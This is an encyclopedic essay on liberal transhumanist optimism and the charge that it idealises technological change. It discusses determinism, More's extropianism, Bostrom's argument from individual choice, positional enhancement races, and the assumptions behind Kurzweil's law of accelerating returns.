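# Liberal transhumanist optimism about technology and the charge that it idealises technological change

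## What optimists and critics disagree about

Transhumanism is the view that humans may and should use technology to exceed their present biological limits, such as ageing, disease, and how fast they can think and how much they can remember. Liberal transhumanists believe that individuals should decide whether to enhance themselves, and that public institutions should make enhancement safe and accessible. Liberal transhumanism took shape in the 1990s, and most of its supporters have also believed that continued technological progress will, on the whole, make life much better.

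Philosophers and scholars in science and technology studies, the field that examines how societies make and use technology, dispute that last belief. They charge liberal transhumanists with idealising technological change, and argue that people, firms, laws and habits influence which inventions appear, how they work outside the laboratory and who gains from them. On this view, nobody can predict a society's future from the future of its machines alone. Some transhumanists reply that the critics mistake what they believe. Max More, a philosopher who helped to found the movement, argued in Metanexus' *H+* that most of the objections raised by one of these critics, Don Ihde, apply only to views that few or no transhumanists hold.

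Optimists and critics therefore disagree partly about who believes what. Hardly anyone denies that societies shape technologies to some degree, and the harder disagreement is over what this implies for the optimists' forecast of a much better life. Optimists think the forecast still holds, because people want useful inventions badly enough to adapt to them. Critics think it looks plausible only as long as it leaves out this adaptation. The dispute extends beyond enhancement, since several people who argued for transhumanism later described advanced AI as a threat to human survival, and critics have found the same assumptions in that warning.

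### Transhumanism and techno-optimism

*The Transhumanist Declaration*, the movement's best-known statement of principles, is cautious about the future. In it, Baily, Sandberg and colleagues (1998) favour wide personal choice over memory aids, life extension, reproductive technology and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later). In the version that the association Humanity+ adopted in 2009, they also warn that some realistic scenarios end in the loss of most or all of what people value, and that "although all progress is change, not all change is progress". They call for a social order able to carry out responsible decisions.

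One of the signatories, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, names two freedoms in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) that make the view liberal. Morphological freedom is broad discretion over which technologies to apply to oneself, and reproductive freedom is the right of parents to decide which reproductive technologies to use. He thinks a liberal democracy should normally restrict these freedoms only when someone abuses them to harm another person. He also holds that enhancements should be widely available, which is a demand that events cannot refute as they could a forecast.

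*Techno-Optimism*, by the philosopher John Danaher, defines techno-optimism as the stance that technology plays a key role in ensuring that the good prevails over the bad. This stance has strong and weak forms, and it is separate from transhumanism. Someone may defend the right to take memory drugs but expect them to do society little good, or credit vaccines and fertiliser with most of human progress but have no wish to live to two hundred. Liberal transhumanist optimism combines support for the freedom to use enhancement technologies with the techno-optimist forecast that technology will do good. The charge of idealisation mainly concerns the forecast.

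Other critics object that enhancement violates human nature or dignity. Francis Fukuyama fears that it would deprive some people of the equal moral status on which liberal democracy depends. Jürgen Habermas worries that people who know that somebody programmed their genes may no longer relate to others as free equals. Michael Sandel worries that the drive to perfect our children crowds out an acceptance of life as a gift. Bostrom replied to Fukuyama that Western societies have extended full moral status to new groups before, and to Habermas that a person with chosen genes has as much choice in life as one whose genes came by chance. The objection about human nature would stand even if every enhancement worked as promised and reached everybody. The charge of idealisation, which is the subject from here on, does not depend on there being anything wrong with becoming posthuman.

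### When a simplification does harm

Philosophers of science use "idealise" to mean describing something with assumptions that one knows or suspects to be false. Physicists do this constantly and with good reason. A calculation that ignores air resistance is nearly right for a lead ball falling off a table but badly wrong for a parachutist, because only the parachutist's result depends on that assumption. One can test whether a conclusion depends on a simplification by substituting a more accurate assumption and working out the conclusion again.

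Suppose a drug adds ten years to the life of anyone who takes it. A writer arguing that medicine can slow ageing can safely assume that everybody takes the drug, because the biology would be the same if only one person did. But in an argument about society, such as a forecast of life expectancy, the result depends on who can get the drug. If only one person in ten can get it, the average gain is one year. If governments then raise the pension age for everyone, the nine in ten without the drug may be worse off than before.

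In ordinary speech, to idealise also means to describe a thing as better than it is, and critics of transhumanism often intend both senses. The distinction is useful because even a forecast that machines will exterminate humanity can idealise in the philosopher's sense, if it describes a society in which nothing hinders a new machine.

### How technology and society shape each other

The simplification critics name most often is technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society mostly follows. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, traces the modern debate to Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you the feudal lord and the steam-mill the industrial capitalist. The view combines the claim that nobody really steers the course of invention with the claim that inventions, once made, determine how people live. A person can hold either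 claim without the other. The order of discoveries might be fixed while each society chooses what to do with them, or a few laboratories might choose freely what to invent while everyone else has to live with the result.

Determinism also has a hard and a soft form. In the hard form, technology causes certain changes by itself, in any setting. Most social scientists reject this, according to *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022), a collection of papers by critics of the technology industry. In the soft form, technology still has a causal power of its own, but context can strengthen or weaken its effect. A hard determinist would say that the printing press produced mass literacy, while a soft determinist would say that it encouraged literacy, and did so more where schools existed and censors were weak. Few writers call themselves determinists, although the political scientist Allan Dafoe has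 defended a limited version.

In 1984 the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker set out a rival approach, the social construction of technology, using the bicycle as their example. The leading machine of the 1870s was the Ordinary, or penny-farthing, which had an enormous front wheel. Pinch and Bijker asked what different groups had wanted from it, rather than treating it as a clumsy step towards a better machine. Athletic young men prized the high wheel because it was fast and took nerve to ride, while women in long skirts and older riders found it dangerous. The groups saw different faults, and for years designers worked on different remedies at the same time. The air-filled tyre was introduced in 1888 to reduce vibration. Sporting cyclists did not regard vibration as a problem, and they laughed at the tyre until riders using it began to win races. By the end of the 1890s, the word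 "bicycle" ordinarily meant the low-wheeled safety bicycle with air tyres.

The story is good evidence that a machine does not determine a single path for its own development. But it does not show that users can make a technology into anything they like, because air tyres were faster in races however much people ridiculed them.

Social construction emphasises what people do to technology, while co-production is the claim that technologies and social orders shape each other at the same time. For example, cyclists campaigned for better roads, and women who cycled helped to change what women could wear and how far they could travel alone, which enlarged the market for bicycles that women could ride. Researchers who take this view study the sociotechnical system, which is a technology together with the people, rules, firms and infrastructure through which it works.

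Green (2021), in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, shows why the choice of unit of analysis matters in practice. Engineers who wanted to stop algorithms from discriminating often adopted narrow mathematical definitions of fairness and adjusted the software to fit them. Someone who studied only the software might have reported success, even though the social conditions that produce much of the harm remained.

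### The four assumptions

Critics use different terms for the assumptions they attribute to optimists, so this reference groups these assumptions under four names: inevitability, steady progress, separate effects and shared benefits. No critic uses exactly this list, and few optimists would accept all of it. A pessimist can also argue from any of the four.

Inevitability is the assumption that what can be built will be built. It leads hopeful people to expect that no ban will delay a cure for ageing for long, and fearful people to expect that no ban will stop a dangerous machine. Both groups then consider fewer choices. Green describes how ethics programmes in the technology industry take AI as given and so discuss how to build it better, never whether to build it. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) locates the assumption one step earlier, in the belief that AI will transform society at all. People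 overlook that question because the argument about whether the transformation will ruin us, rather than save us, attracts more attention. The belief in inevitability may also help to bring about what it predicts. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a remark by the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that when influential people believe technology drives history, their belief has consequences whether or not it is true.

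*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) finds determinism on both sides of the AI debate. Its examples are the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects advanced AI to destroy humanity unless governments halt its development, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who rejects determinism in theory but treats every alternative to market-driven innovation as a mistake. The label fits MIRI only partly, because MIRI campaigns for a halt and so must think one is possible. It considers the destruction of humanity inevitable only if nobody intervenes.

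Steady progress is the assumption that past trends will continue. The trend may be in what machines can do or in how well people live, and writers move from one to the other without saying so. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives talk, identifies the claims that make this possible. Technological determinism holds only that technology is the main driver of social change. The executives' doctrine adds that such change is inherently progressive and that technology is better than every other way of solving problems. Without these added claims, growth in machine capability can just as well lead to a machine that nobody controls. People who fear that outcome assume, just as optimists do, that capability will keep growing.

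The assumption of separate effects is that a device does its job whatever the institutions around it. A longevity drug would then lengthen lives in any country, and an AI system that tried to escape would succeed in any laboratory, under any law. Some objections to this come from inside the movement. An essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank with transhumanist roots, accepts that WikiLeaks affected society but attributes the effect to its users' political decisions, not to the technology. Danaher, who defends a modest techno-optimism, thinks the stance is most credible when it is conditional on social institutions. On the pessimists' side, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that scenarios of AI catastrophe should drop determinism's simplifications when they describe how people and advanced AI will interact. The same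 preprint accepts that determinism is useful for drawing attention to limits, such as energy supply, that will constrain any future system.

Shared benefits is the assumption that gains spread to most people. IEET's essayist also doubts this, arguing that new bodies and longer lives would do little to change a society built on racism and class. The difference between a demand and a forecast matters most for this assumption. Bostrom can call for wide availability without assuming anything about what governments will do, but the forecast that technology will make life much better for people in general is correct only if the gains reach them. Less obviously, the assumption can also support fear. The bioethicist Leon Kass predicts that mastery over our own nature will end in drug-induced contentment and the loss of love and longing. This could be the fate of mankind only if nearly everyone received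 the comforts.

The words "optimist" and "pessimist" don't show which of these assumptions a person accepts. Someone who expects an AI catastrophe may accept inevitability and steady progress in what machines can do, but entirely reject shared benefits. An optimist in Danaher's modest sense may reject inevitability and separate effects but still hope, because they think people can build the institutions that good outcomes require. Critics of the industry who focus on society can also be fatalistic. *The Stories We Govern By* finds fatalism in the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), a group that opposes both MIRI and Andreessen, because DAIR holds that present funding and research norms inherently steer AI towards reinforcing existing hierarchies. Yet DAIR also calls for communities to resist and build alternatives, which they could do only if AI can be steered differently.

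## The liberal transhumanist case for technology, 1990–2005

Bostrom (2005) writes in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* that the human desire for new capacities is as ancient as the species itself, but this desire has not always gone with liberal politics. In *Cosmos-Politanism*, Bell and Taillandier begin their history of transhumanist political thought with two British scientists of the 1920s, J.B.S. Haldane and J.D. Bernal. Both expected biology to remake humanity and thought society had to abolish capitalism on the way. Transhumanism turned liberal during and after the Cold War, as its centre moved from Britain to the United States. The people who organised it there around 1990 admired the free market and distrusted almost every other institution.

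### Max More's extropianism

In 1988 Max More and Tom W. Bell, a fellow student at the University of Southern California, started a magazine called *Extropy*. They used the word as a metaphor for how intelligent, vital and capable of improvement a living thing or an organisation is. Their philosophy of increasing extropy, called Extropianism, combined transhumanism with libertarian politics. More published the first list of Extropian principles in 1990 and revised it for over a decade.

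The five principles in *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996) are boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. A spontaneous order is a pattern that nobody designs, such as an ecosystem or a market. More took his case for markets largely from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that prices carry information no planner could collect. If a copper mine floods, the price of copper rises, and manufacturers who can easily use aluminium switch to it without hearing of the flood. More extended this reasoning to society as a whole. He thought people were evolving away from "tribalism, feudalism, authoritarianism, and democracy" towards a network of independent agents whose plans the market would coordinate. In a profile in the Ottawa Citizen (1995), he proposed dealing with pollution by making the air private property.

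Other extropians considered where such a society could exist. Tom Bell proposed a community called Extropia on the open sea, outside any state's territory, and More thought that settlers in space would have more room for experiment than anyone on Earth. Bell and Taillandier conclude that extropianism did away with every social institution except the market. But a market in air would still need courts to decide who owned which air and police to enforce their rulings. Some extropians accepted a minimal state for these purposes, while most wanted private firms to do this work too.

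More soon moderated his politics. *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0* (More, 1998) replaces "spontaneous order" with "open society", a phrase the philosopher Karl Popper also used. More now supports the rule of law, treats no economic structure as an ultimate end, and accepts that open societies can contain bureaucracies as long as people are free to leave them. He recommends improving institutions one at a time, because changes to complex systems have unintended consequences. He also wants designers to fit tools to people, rather than make people conform to tools. A sociologist of technology could agree with most of these positions.

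But More's forecast became firmer as his politics became more cautious. In the 1996 text, he expects enormous changes "that we can use" to expand our opportunities and improve our lives. In the 1998 text, these changes "will vastly expand" our opportunities, and More (2003), in *Principles of Extropy*, keeps the stronger wording. In all three versions, he supports the forecast by observing that science is accelerating, living standards are rising and moral practices are evolving, and projecting that progress will continue. This is the assumption of steady progress, which treats science, living standards and morals as a single trend.

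More (2013), in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, says that transhumanists need not believe progress is inevitable. His principles include optimism, which he renamed "practical optimism" in 1998. He describes it as an attitude that moves people to act, unlike the passive faith that God or the state will provide. The distinction is reasonable, because someone can open a restaurant confidently and still know that many restaurants fail. The distinction answers the charge that he treats progress as inevitable, but not the charge that he projected past trends forward, because an attitude needs no trend to support it. Some extropians had doubts too. When a member of their mailing list complained that the first principle was overly simplistic about progress, More (2000) replied that he sympathised but did not entirely agree.

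### The World Transhumanist Association and democratic transhumanism

In 1998 Nick Bostrom and David Pearce, a British philosopher who wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering, founded the World Transhumanist Association (WTA). They wanted to make transhumanism academically respectable and open it to people who were not libertarians. In the same year an international group that included Bostrom, Pearce and More wrote the Transhumanist Declaration. They called for forums where people could rationally debate what to do about new technologies. They also wrote that it would be tragic to lose the benefits of technology to needless prohibitions, and equally tragic if a disaster or war involving advanced technology ended intelligent life.

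The early text opens with the prediction that "Humanity will be radically changed by technology in the future". In the 2009 version, humanity only "stands to be profoundly affected by science and technology". The earlier wording comes close to technological determinism because it describes humanity only as something technology acts on. The later wording leaves room for people to influence the result.

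The most thorough criticism of the libertarians came from another transhumanist, the sociologist James Hughes. In *The Politics of Transhumanism*, Hughes (2001) traces the movement to a white, male and affluent American internet culture and its typical militant libertarianism. He argues in a later version, IEET's *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, that this background left transhumanists unable to answer people who worried whether new technologies would be safe and fairly shared. He adds that libertarians had little interest in building solidarity between "posthumans" and "normals".

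Hughes set out his alternative, democratic transhumanism, in the book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004). He argues that people live better when they have more control over the forces that shape their lives. Technology gives them control over nature and their own bodies, while democracy gives them control over employers, governments and one another, so someone who values control should want both. He wants regulators to test enhancements for safety and public health systems to provide them to everyone. He also wants citizenship to depend on personhood, roughly self-awareness and the capacity to reason, rather than on membership of the human species. In IEET's *Democratic Transhumanism 2.0*, he expects disputes over who counts as a person to create a new political divide, as disputes over property created the one between left and right.

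Bell and Taillandier call both the extropians and the WTA liberal in the broad sense of putting individual liberty and a capitalist economy first. Among these liberals, they distinguish libertarians, who rejected the state, from those who wanted states and markets to govern technology together. Only the latter are liberal transhumanists in the narrower sense, which includes a role for public institutions. Taillandier's *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat* sorts transhumanist visions of the future into libertarian, liberal and conservative ones. Their themes run from revolutionary change, through gradual improvement by the ethical use of enhancement, to the preservation of intelligence and civilisation against existential risk. One person could hold more than one of these views, and Bostrom wrote in support of both gradual enhancement and preservation.

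### The argument from individual choice

Bostrom gave the liberal case its fullest form in *Transhumanist Values*, an essay of the early 2000s. He starts by claiming that the lives now open to humans are a small part of the possible ones. A chimpanzee can't grasp what it is like to follow a philosophical argument, and we may be equally unable to grasp some experiences that would be very good for us, though Bostrom doesn't claim to know that such experiences exist. He borrows the philosopher David Lewis's idea that something is valuable for a person if they would want to want it once they knew it fully and thought about it clearly. If that is right, people's own values may already favour ways of living that they can't yet imagine, and they have a reason to explore them.

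He then claims that technology can make some of these ways of living possible. Education and culture can improve people only within the limits of the human brain and lifespan, but medicine might extend those limits. For this part of the argument to hold, the technology must have a reasonable chance of working, but it need not arrive by a particular date.

Bostrom thinks individuals should decide for themselves whether to use these technologies, because people value different things and because governments that tried to improve the human stock in the twentieth century did terrible things. Max More had called this right "morphological freedom" in 1993, and Anders Sandberg, another signatory of the Declaration, defended it in 2001 by deriving it from older rights. Sandberg argued that the rights to life and to the pursuit of happiness would be worth little if others controlled one's body, and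 that for some people pursuing happiness includes changing their bodies. Morphological freedom also protects people who refuse to change theirs.

To show that society also gains, Bostrom needs the further claim that a society will be better off if its members choose enhancements that improve their own lives. He makes this depend on several conditions. He asks for global security, so that nobody destroys civilisation before people can benefit, and for continued technological progress. He also asks for wide access, because it would fall short of the ideal if only a small elite could become posthuman. Finally, he wants open discussion and a readiness to admit that one's present views may be wrong. He says in the essay that transhumanism does not entail technological optimism, and he includes wider inequality and the erosion of human relationships among the possible harms.

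Critics who accuse liberal transhumanists of taking shared benefits for granted often leave out these conditions. Bostrom also proposed policies to meet them. Bell and Taillandier report that he wanted the state to subsidise beneficial enhancements and outlaw harmful ones, thought the libertarian approach less suitable for reproduction than for other matters, and doubted that the market alone would preserve leisure and play.

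One weakness of the conditions is that the technology may affect whether anyone can meet them. Suppose ten people earn the same income, and one of them buys a treatment that doubles that person's income. The buyer's share of the group's income rises from 10% to about 18%. The buyer now has more money to oppose the taxes that would pay for everyone else's treatment, and more to lose if rivals catch up. Prices might fall quickly enough to prevent this, or voters might insist on public provision, as they often have with vaccines.

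More added what he called the proactionary principle, a rule for deciding when to restrict a technology. It came out of an online conference that his Extropy Institute held in 2004, and he directed it against the precautionary principle. Under the strong form of the precautionary principle, regulators should hold back a new technology until its developers show that it is safe. More objected that this ignores the harm done by waiting. He wanted regulators to base risk assessments on the available science, not popular fears, to count the benefits lost through a restriction, to keep restrictions proportionate to the size and probability of the harm, and to protect the freedom to experiment.

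Suppose a new drug would save 10,000 lives a year, and a regulator is considering three more years of tests. There is a one in ten chance that the drug has a hidden flaw that would kill 50,000 people, which the tests would reveal. If the drug is sound, the delay would lose 30,000 lives. If we count that loss in full whether or not the drug is flawed, the regulator should approve the drug now, because the tests would save 5,000 lives on average. If the chance of a flaw were nine in ten, the tests would save 45,000 lives on average and the regulator should wait. The principle therefore doesn't always favour speed, but it does need probabilities, which nobody may have for a really new technology. Averages are also a poor guide when one of the possible losses is permanent. Bostrom thought existential risks called for international control for this reason, since humanity cannot learn from its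 own extinction.

### What the members believed

The association surveyed its members several times, so their views can be compared with those of the best-known writers. Hughes (2007), in *H+ and Religion*, reports that more than 1,100 members answered surveys in 2004 and 2005, and that about 45% of the membership lived in the United States. Hughes, in *Technoprogressivism*, says that 40% to 50% of transhumanists in such polls were on the political left and only a quarter were on the economic right. These polls suggest that libertarians were already a minority of respondents. A later comparison of surveys on the IEET website found that transhumanists were mainly white, male, educated and non-religious, but that no political view had an overwhelming majority.

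In 2007 the association received 760 responses, about 90% of them from men. In *Transhumanists as Nihilists*, Reynolds (2008) was struck that almost a third of respondents expected emerging technologies to cause an "abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2040", and that only 46% believed humans and posthumans could coexist in one society. Reynolds, writing for a group critical of human genetic enhancement, inferred that most members expected serious social conflict and promoted the technologies anyway.

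The figures don't fully support his inference. Someone who doesn't agree that coexistence is possible may have no opinion about it, rather than predicting a war. A person who expects an upheaval doesn't necessarily welcome it either, since they may have joined the association to prepare for it.

The sample is also a weak guide to the membership. The association claimed more than 5,000 members in that decade, so about 15% of them replied, and the people who answer such surveys are usually the keenest. About 350 respondents believed in coexistence. The true share among 5,000 members could therefore be anywhere from 7%, if everyone who didn't reply disagreed, to 92%, if they all agreed. Neither extreme is likely, but the replies alone aren't enough to establish the true figure. And a sample that is nine-tenths male is weak evidence of how women regard reproductive technologies, although women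 would bear most of the physical burden of many of them.

The survey is much better evidence against claims about what all transhumanists think. Even a poor sample can refute a generalisation, and this one includes hundreds of committed transhumanists who did not say that humans and posthumans could live together. They, at least, did not assume that society would adapt to enhancement without friction.

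### When everyone buys the same advantage

An objection from economics is that individual choices may not add up to a social benefit, even if every enhancement is safe and everyone can afford it. Some goods are positional, which means that their value to one person depends on how much of them other people have. Height is partly positional. If three people each pay to become 5 centimetres taller, their ranking by height stays the same and all three have less money.

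They may each choose to pay anyway. Suppose Ann and Ben are equally tall and compete for a job worth £10,000. The employer always picks the taller candidate and tosses a coin if they are the same height. A treatment that adds 5 centimetres costs £2,000.

| | Ann's expected gain | Ben's expected gain |
|---|---:|---:|
| Neither buys the treatment | £5,000 | £5,000 |
| Only Ann buys it | £8,000 | £0 |
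| Only Ben buys it | £0 | £8,000 |
| Both buy it | £3,000 | £3,000 |

Ann is £3,000 better off if she buys the treatment, whatever Ben does, and the same is true of Ben. If both choose freely and sensibly, both buy it, and each ends up £2,000 worse off than if neither had. Nobody has forced or deceived them, and neither has misjudged their own interests. The example shows that free choices which are each good for the chooser can add up to a loss for everyone, so the liberal argument needs some further reason to expect a gain.

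Bostrom had considered this objection in a 2003 essay on human genetic enhancement, where he separates advantages that are only positional from those that would still be worth having if everybody had them. Health is the clearest case, because a person free of arthritis is better off even if all their neighbours are free of it too. Suppose the treatment that Ann and Ben buy also prevents an illness, a benefit worth £3,000 to each of them. If both buy it, each has an expected gain of £6,000, which is better than the £5,000 they would have had without it. If preventing the illness were worth only £1,500, each would end up with £4,500, and competing would still leave them worse off. Because their advantages in the competition for the job cancel out, society gains from the treatment only if its other benefits exceed its cost.

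The value of intelligence is partly positional, since only one candidate can come top in an examination. But intelligent people can also enjoy things that others cannot follow, and can be useful to people who are less clever. If Ann beats Ben to a job and then designs a cheaper water pump, Ben may still benefit from the pump. How much of the value of intelligence is positional is an empirical question. Economists have debated a similar one for decades: how much of a graduate's higher pay reflects skill, and how much reflects having outranked other applicants.

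The reply therefore supports part of the liberal case. It gives good grounds for expecting society to gain from treatments against disease and probably from better memory or reasoning, but not from whatever people buy. It also gives the state a reason to discourage purely positional enhancements. A tax of more than £3,000 would stop Ann and Ben from buying a treatment that only made them taller, and leave both better off. Bostrom could accept such a tax, but the early extropians could not, because they regarded coercion for the good of the whole as unacceptable.

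### "Societal blindness" and advanced capitalism

Economists who object to positional races find a gap in the transhumanists' theory of society, but Ghiman (2022), in *What society for our posthuman future*, doubts that they have such a theory at all. He accuses them of "societal blindness", meaning that they discuss the individual and the species but hardly ever the society in between. His main example is *We Have Always Been Cyborgs* (2022), by the philosopher Stefan Lorenz Sorgner. Sorgner calls humans cyborgs because the word goes back to the Greek for a ship's helmsman, and parents and teachers have always steered the young. Ghiman replies that if people need this steering to survive, any account of human improvement has to cover the society that does it.

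Ghiman also argues that Sorgner's position is inconsistent. Sorgner accepts deliberate intervention in human genes but rejects utopian plans for society as dangerous to pluralism. He would thus let us redesign our biology but leave our institutions, which people made in the first place, to evolve. The only justification Ghiman can see is the belief that liberal democracy is the last stage of social evolution, so that any further change would be for the worse. He says this belief is an interpretation of history, not a fact.

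Ghiman extends the charge to most or all transhumanists, but he argues for it from a single book. The charge doesn't fit Hughes, who wrote at length about health care, regulation and citizenship, or Bostrom, who proposed subsidies and prohibitions. More could point to his 2013 statement that transhumanists should understand "technology" broadly enough to include the design of organisations, economies and political systems. Sorgner could also say that one can reject a blueprint for the perfect society but still reform the existing one piece by piece, as More recommended in 1998. Of these writers, More in 1996 fits Ghiman's description best. He wanted to redesign human bodies without limit, but he compared society to an ecosystem and warned against trying to control it.

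Bell and Taillandier make a more careful version of the same criticism. They find that most transhumanists see re-engineering human biology, rather than designing better institutions, as the main way for people to flourish. They accept that transhumanists have views about institutions, and claim only that transhumanists treat institutions as secondary. This version is harder to refute, since even Bostrom treats security and access mainly as conditions for enhancement.

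In *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism* (2024), Alexander Thomas argues that transhumanism is deeply entwined with the ideology of advanced capitalism, and he doubts its promise of unending progress at a time of rising inequality. The worry is that firms will develop profitable enhancements, and workers will take the ones that keep them employed. A drug that let people manage on four hours' sleep might give everyone more free time, which is a non-positional benefit. But if a few ambitious employees used the extra hours to work, their colleagues might have to do the same to keep up, and everyone would end up with a longer working day instead.

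The best answer is that capitalist countries differ a great deal. Some provide medicines to all citizens through a public health service, while others leave many people to pay for their own. Governments have also stopped earlier races of this kind by limiting working hours by law. The extra work would also produce extra goods, so even employees who lost their free time might be richer. Hughes designed his programme for an economy in which firms seek profit, and it does not depend on their becoming generous. This is a good answer to the claim that capitalism must turn enhancement against its users. But an optimist who gives it is relying on labour laws and public health services to produce the benefit, and so gives up the assumption of separate effects.

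## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and the record of its forecasts

Most of the liberal transhumanists were vague about when the technologies they hoped for would arrive. Max More expected science to keep accelerating but didn't say how fast, and Bostrom's argument for enhancement didn't depend on a date. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave dates and rates, so people can check the assumption of steady progress. Many of those dates have now passed.

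### Vinge's argument of 1993

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create an intelligence greater than their own. This intelligence might be a computer, a large network that "wakes up", a person working very closely with a machine, or a human whose brain biologists had improved. He called its arrival the Singularity because he thought all existing ways of predicting the future would then stop working.

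Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based this range on computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades and on which three of his four routes to such an intelligence largely depended. He thought this intelligence would speed up progress and could invent a still greater intelligence in even less time. He compared the change to the appearance of humans, who can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can try out solutions in their heads.

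Vinge also argued that nobody could prevent the Singularity and that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He reasoned that every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage, so a government that bans one only ensures that somebody else gets it first. This argument gives a reason for the assumption of inevitability, and *Making AI Inevitable* notes that the appeal to competition was new to Vinge's argument in 1993.

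Vinge was less certain that superhuman intelligence was possible. If, as some researchers suspected, a single neuron computes far more than most of their colleagues believed, the computers of the day might be ten billion times too weak to match a brain. Hardware would then stop improving in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design of ever more complicated chips. He also thought the Singularity might end in human extinction, and wrote that despite his optimism he would sometimes prefer to view it from a thousand years away.

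Vinge remarked in a parenthesis that without superhuman minds people would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Critics of techno-optimism similarly say that an invention changes little until a society has adapted to it. Vinge avoids this problem only by assuming minds much better than ours at everything, including absorbing inventions.

### How the law is meant to work

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that progress accelerates in a predictable way, with or without a sudden breakthrough in AI. A technology improves slowly at first, then quickly, and then slowly again as engineers approach its limits, so a graph of its performance looks like a stretched letter S. Engineers then turn to a different approach, which begins its own S-curve. Kurzweil claims that the envelope, the curve that encloses all these S-curves, is exponential, so it multiplies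 by the same factor in every period of equal length.

His main example is computing. He plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy on 49 machines from across the twentieth century. Electromechanical calculators gave way to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and performance per dollar rose throughout. It doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2001. Moore's law, the observation that engineers fit twice as many transistors on a chip every two years, describes only the last of these technologies. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

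A succession of S-curves doesn't have to produce an exponential envelope. Suppose a new type of machine appears every fifteen years, each with ten times the peak performance of the one before. After four new types, performance has risen 10,000-fold and the envelope is exponential. If the four instead multiply performance by 10, 4, 2 and 1.5, it has risen only 120-fold and its growth rate is falling. Kurzweil therefore needs a reason to expect each successor to arrive on time and bring a large enough improvement.

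Kurzweil attributes the exponential growth of computing power to feedback, because people use today's computers to design tomorrow's. In his mathematical model, computing power is proportional to what people know about building computers, and this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. Both therefore grow in proportion to their own size, which makes their growth exponential. He then adds that spending on computers is growing too, which makes the growth rate rise.

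The model assumes that a given amount of computing power always yields the same amount of new knowledge. If doubling what engineers know also made each further discovery twice as hard, the added difficulty would cancel out the doubled computing power, and knowledge would grow linearly. Kurzweil's data are good evidence that this didn't happen in computing during the twentieth century, at least while spending rose as fast as it did. They are much weaker evidence about fields in which nobody uses the product to design its successor.

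Critics often compare exponential trends to rabbits in a new habitat, which multiply until they run out of food. Kurzweil replied that technology faces no comparable shortage, because each generation of tools helps create the next, and human ingenuity and changing markets keep supplying new options. He accepted that matter and energy can support only a limited amount of computation, but thought nobody would come near that limit this century.

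### Twenty thousand years in a century

Kurzweil estimated that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade. He concluded that the twenty-first century would contain about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. One can reproduce the figure by multiplying the ten years of each decade by the rate reached at its end:

10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years

This way of counting is generous, because it applies the rate reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is about 14,800 years, and if each decade gets the rate at which it began, the total is 10,230. Kurzweil's claim that a century of progress would take only 25 years fits the same method, which gives 20 years of progress in the first decade, 40 in the second and 40 in the next five years. With a smoothly rising rate, it would take about 30 years. The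 choice of method matters little, though, because 10,000 years of progress in a century would be almost as astonishing as 20,000.

In *Reinventing humanity*, Kurzweil gave another version, in which people make twenty years of progress in the fourteen years to 2014 and the same again in the next seven. Michael Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, objected that this soon becomes absurd if taken literally. If each block of twenty years took half as long as the last, infinite progress would fit into 14 + 7 + 3.5 + … = 28 years, ending in 2028. But this objection counts against the illustration more than against the law, because a rate that doubles every decade never makes progress infinite. The blocks would take roughly 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, shrinking ever more slowly.

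A more serious weakness of the sum is that a "year of progress" is informative about society only if people can measure it and add it up across fields. Computing has a unit, calculations per second per dollar, but medicine, farming and housing do not share that unit. In the discussion of *Review of Kurzweil The Singularity Is Near*, one commenter suspected that technology would look nothing like an exponential without Moore's law and its consequences, and asked how anyone could measure the overall rate. Another pointed out that economies do grow exponentially.

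Economic output is the closest thing to a common unit of progress, and it gives a much smaller figure than Kurzweil's. An economy that grows by 2.8% a year, close to the American average since 1970, doubles both its output and the amount it adds each year in about 25 years. Kurzweil's method of counting then gives 25 × (2 + 4 + 8 + 16) = 750 years of progress in the century. That would still be extraordinary, but it is less than a twenty-fifth of what he claimed. Output is an imperfect measure because it largely misses free services such as online encyclopaedias, but anyone who thinks it misses more than 95% of progress needs to show what the missing progress consists of.

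The sum also requires every necessary part of a process to speed up. Suppose chemists spend four years designing a new drug and doctors then spend eight years testing it on patients. If computers make the design a thousand times faster, development still takes about eight years instead of twelve, so the whole process is only about one and a half times as fast. Regulators might accept shorter trials or let simulations replace some of them, but a trend in computing cannot guarantee that they will.

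In 2001, Kurzweil wrote that the law applied to all of technology. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) restricts it to information technologies and rejects counterexamples such as razors, which have not gone from four blades to eight. The narrower law is easier to defend, but it no longer supports a claim about twenty thousand years of progress in general. He answers that other fields are becoming information technologies. He thinks medicine already has, since researchers can now read the genome and design treatments on computers.

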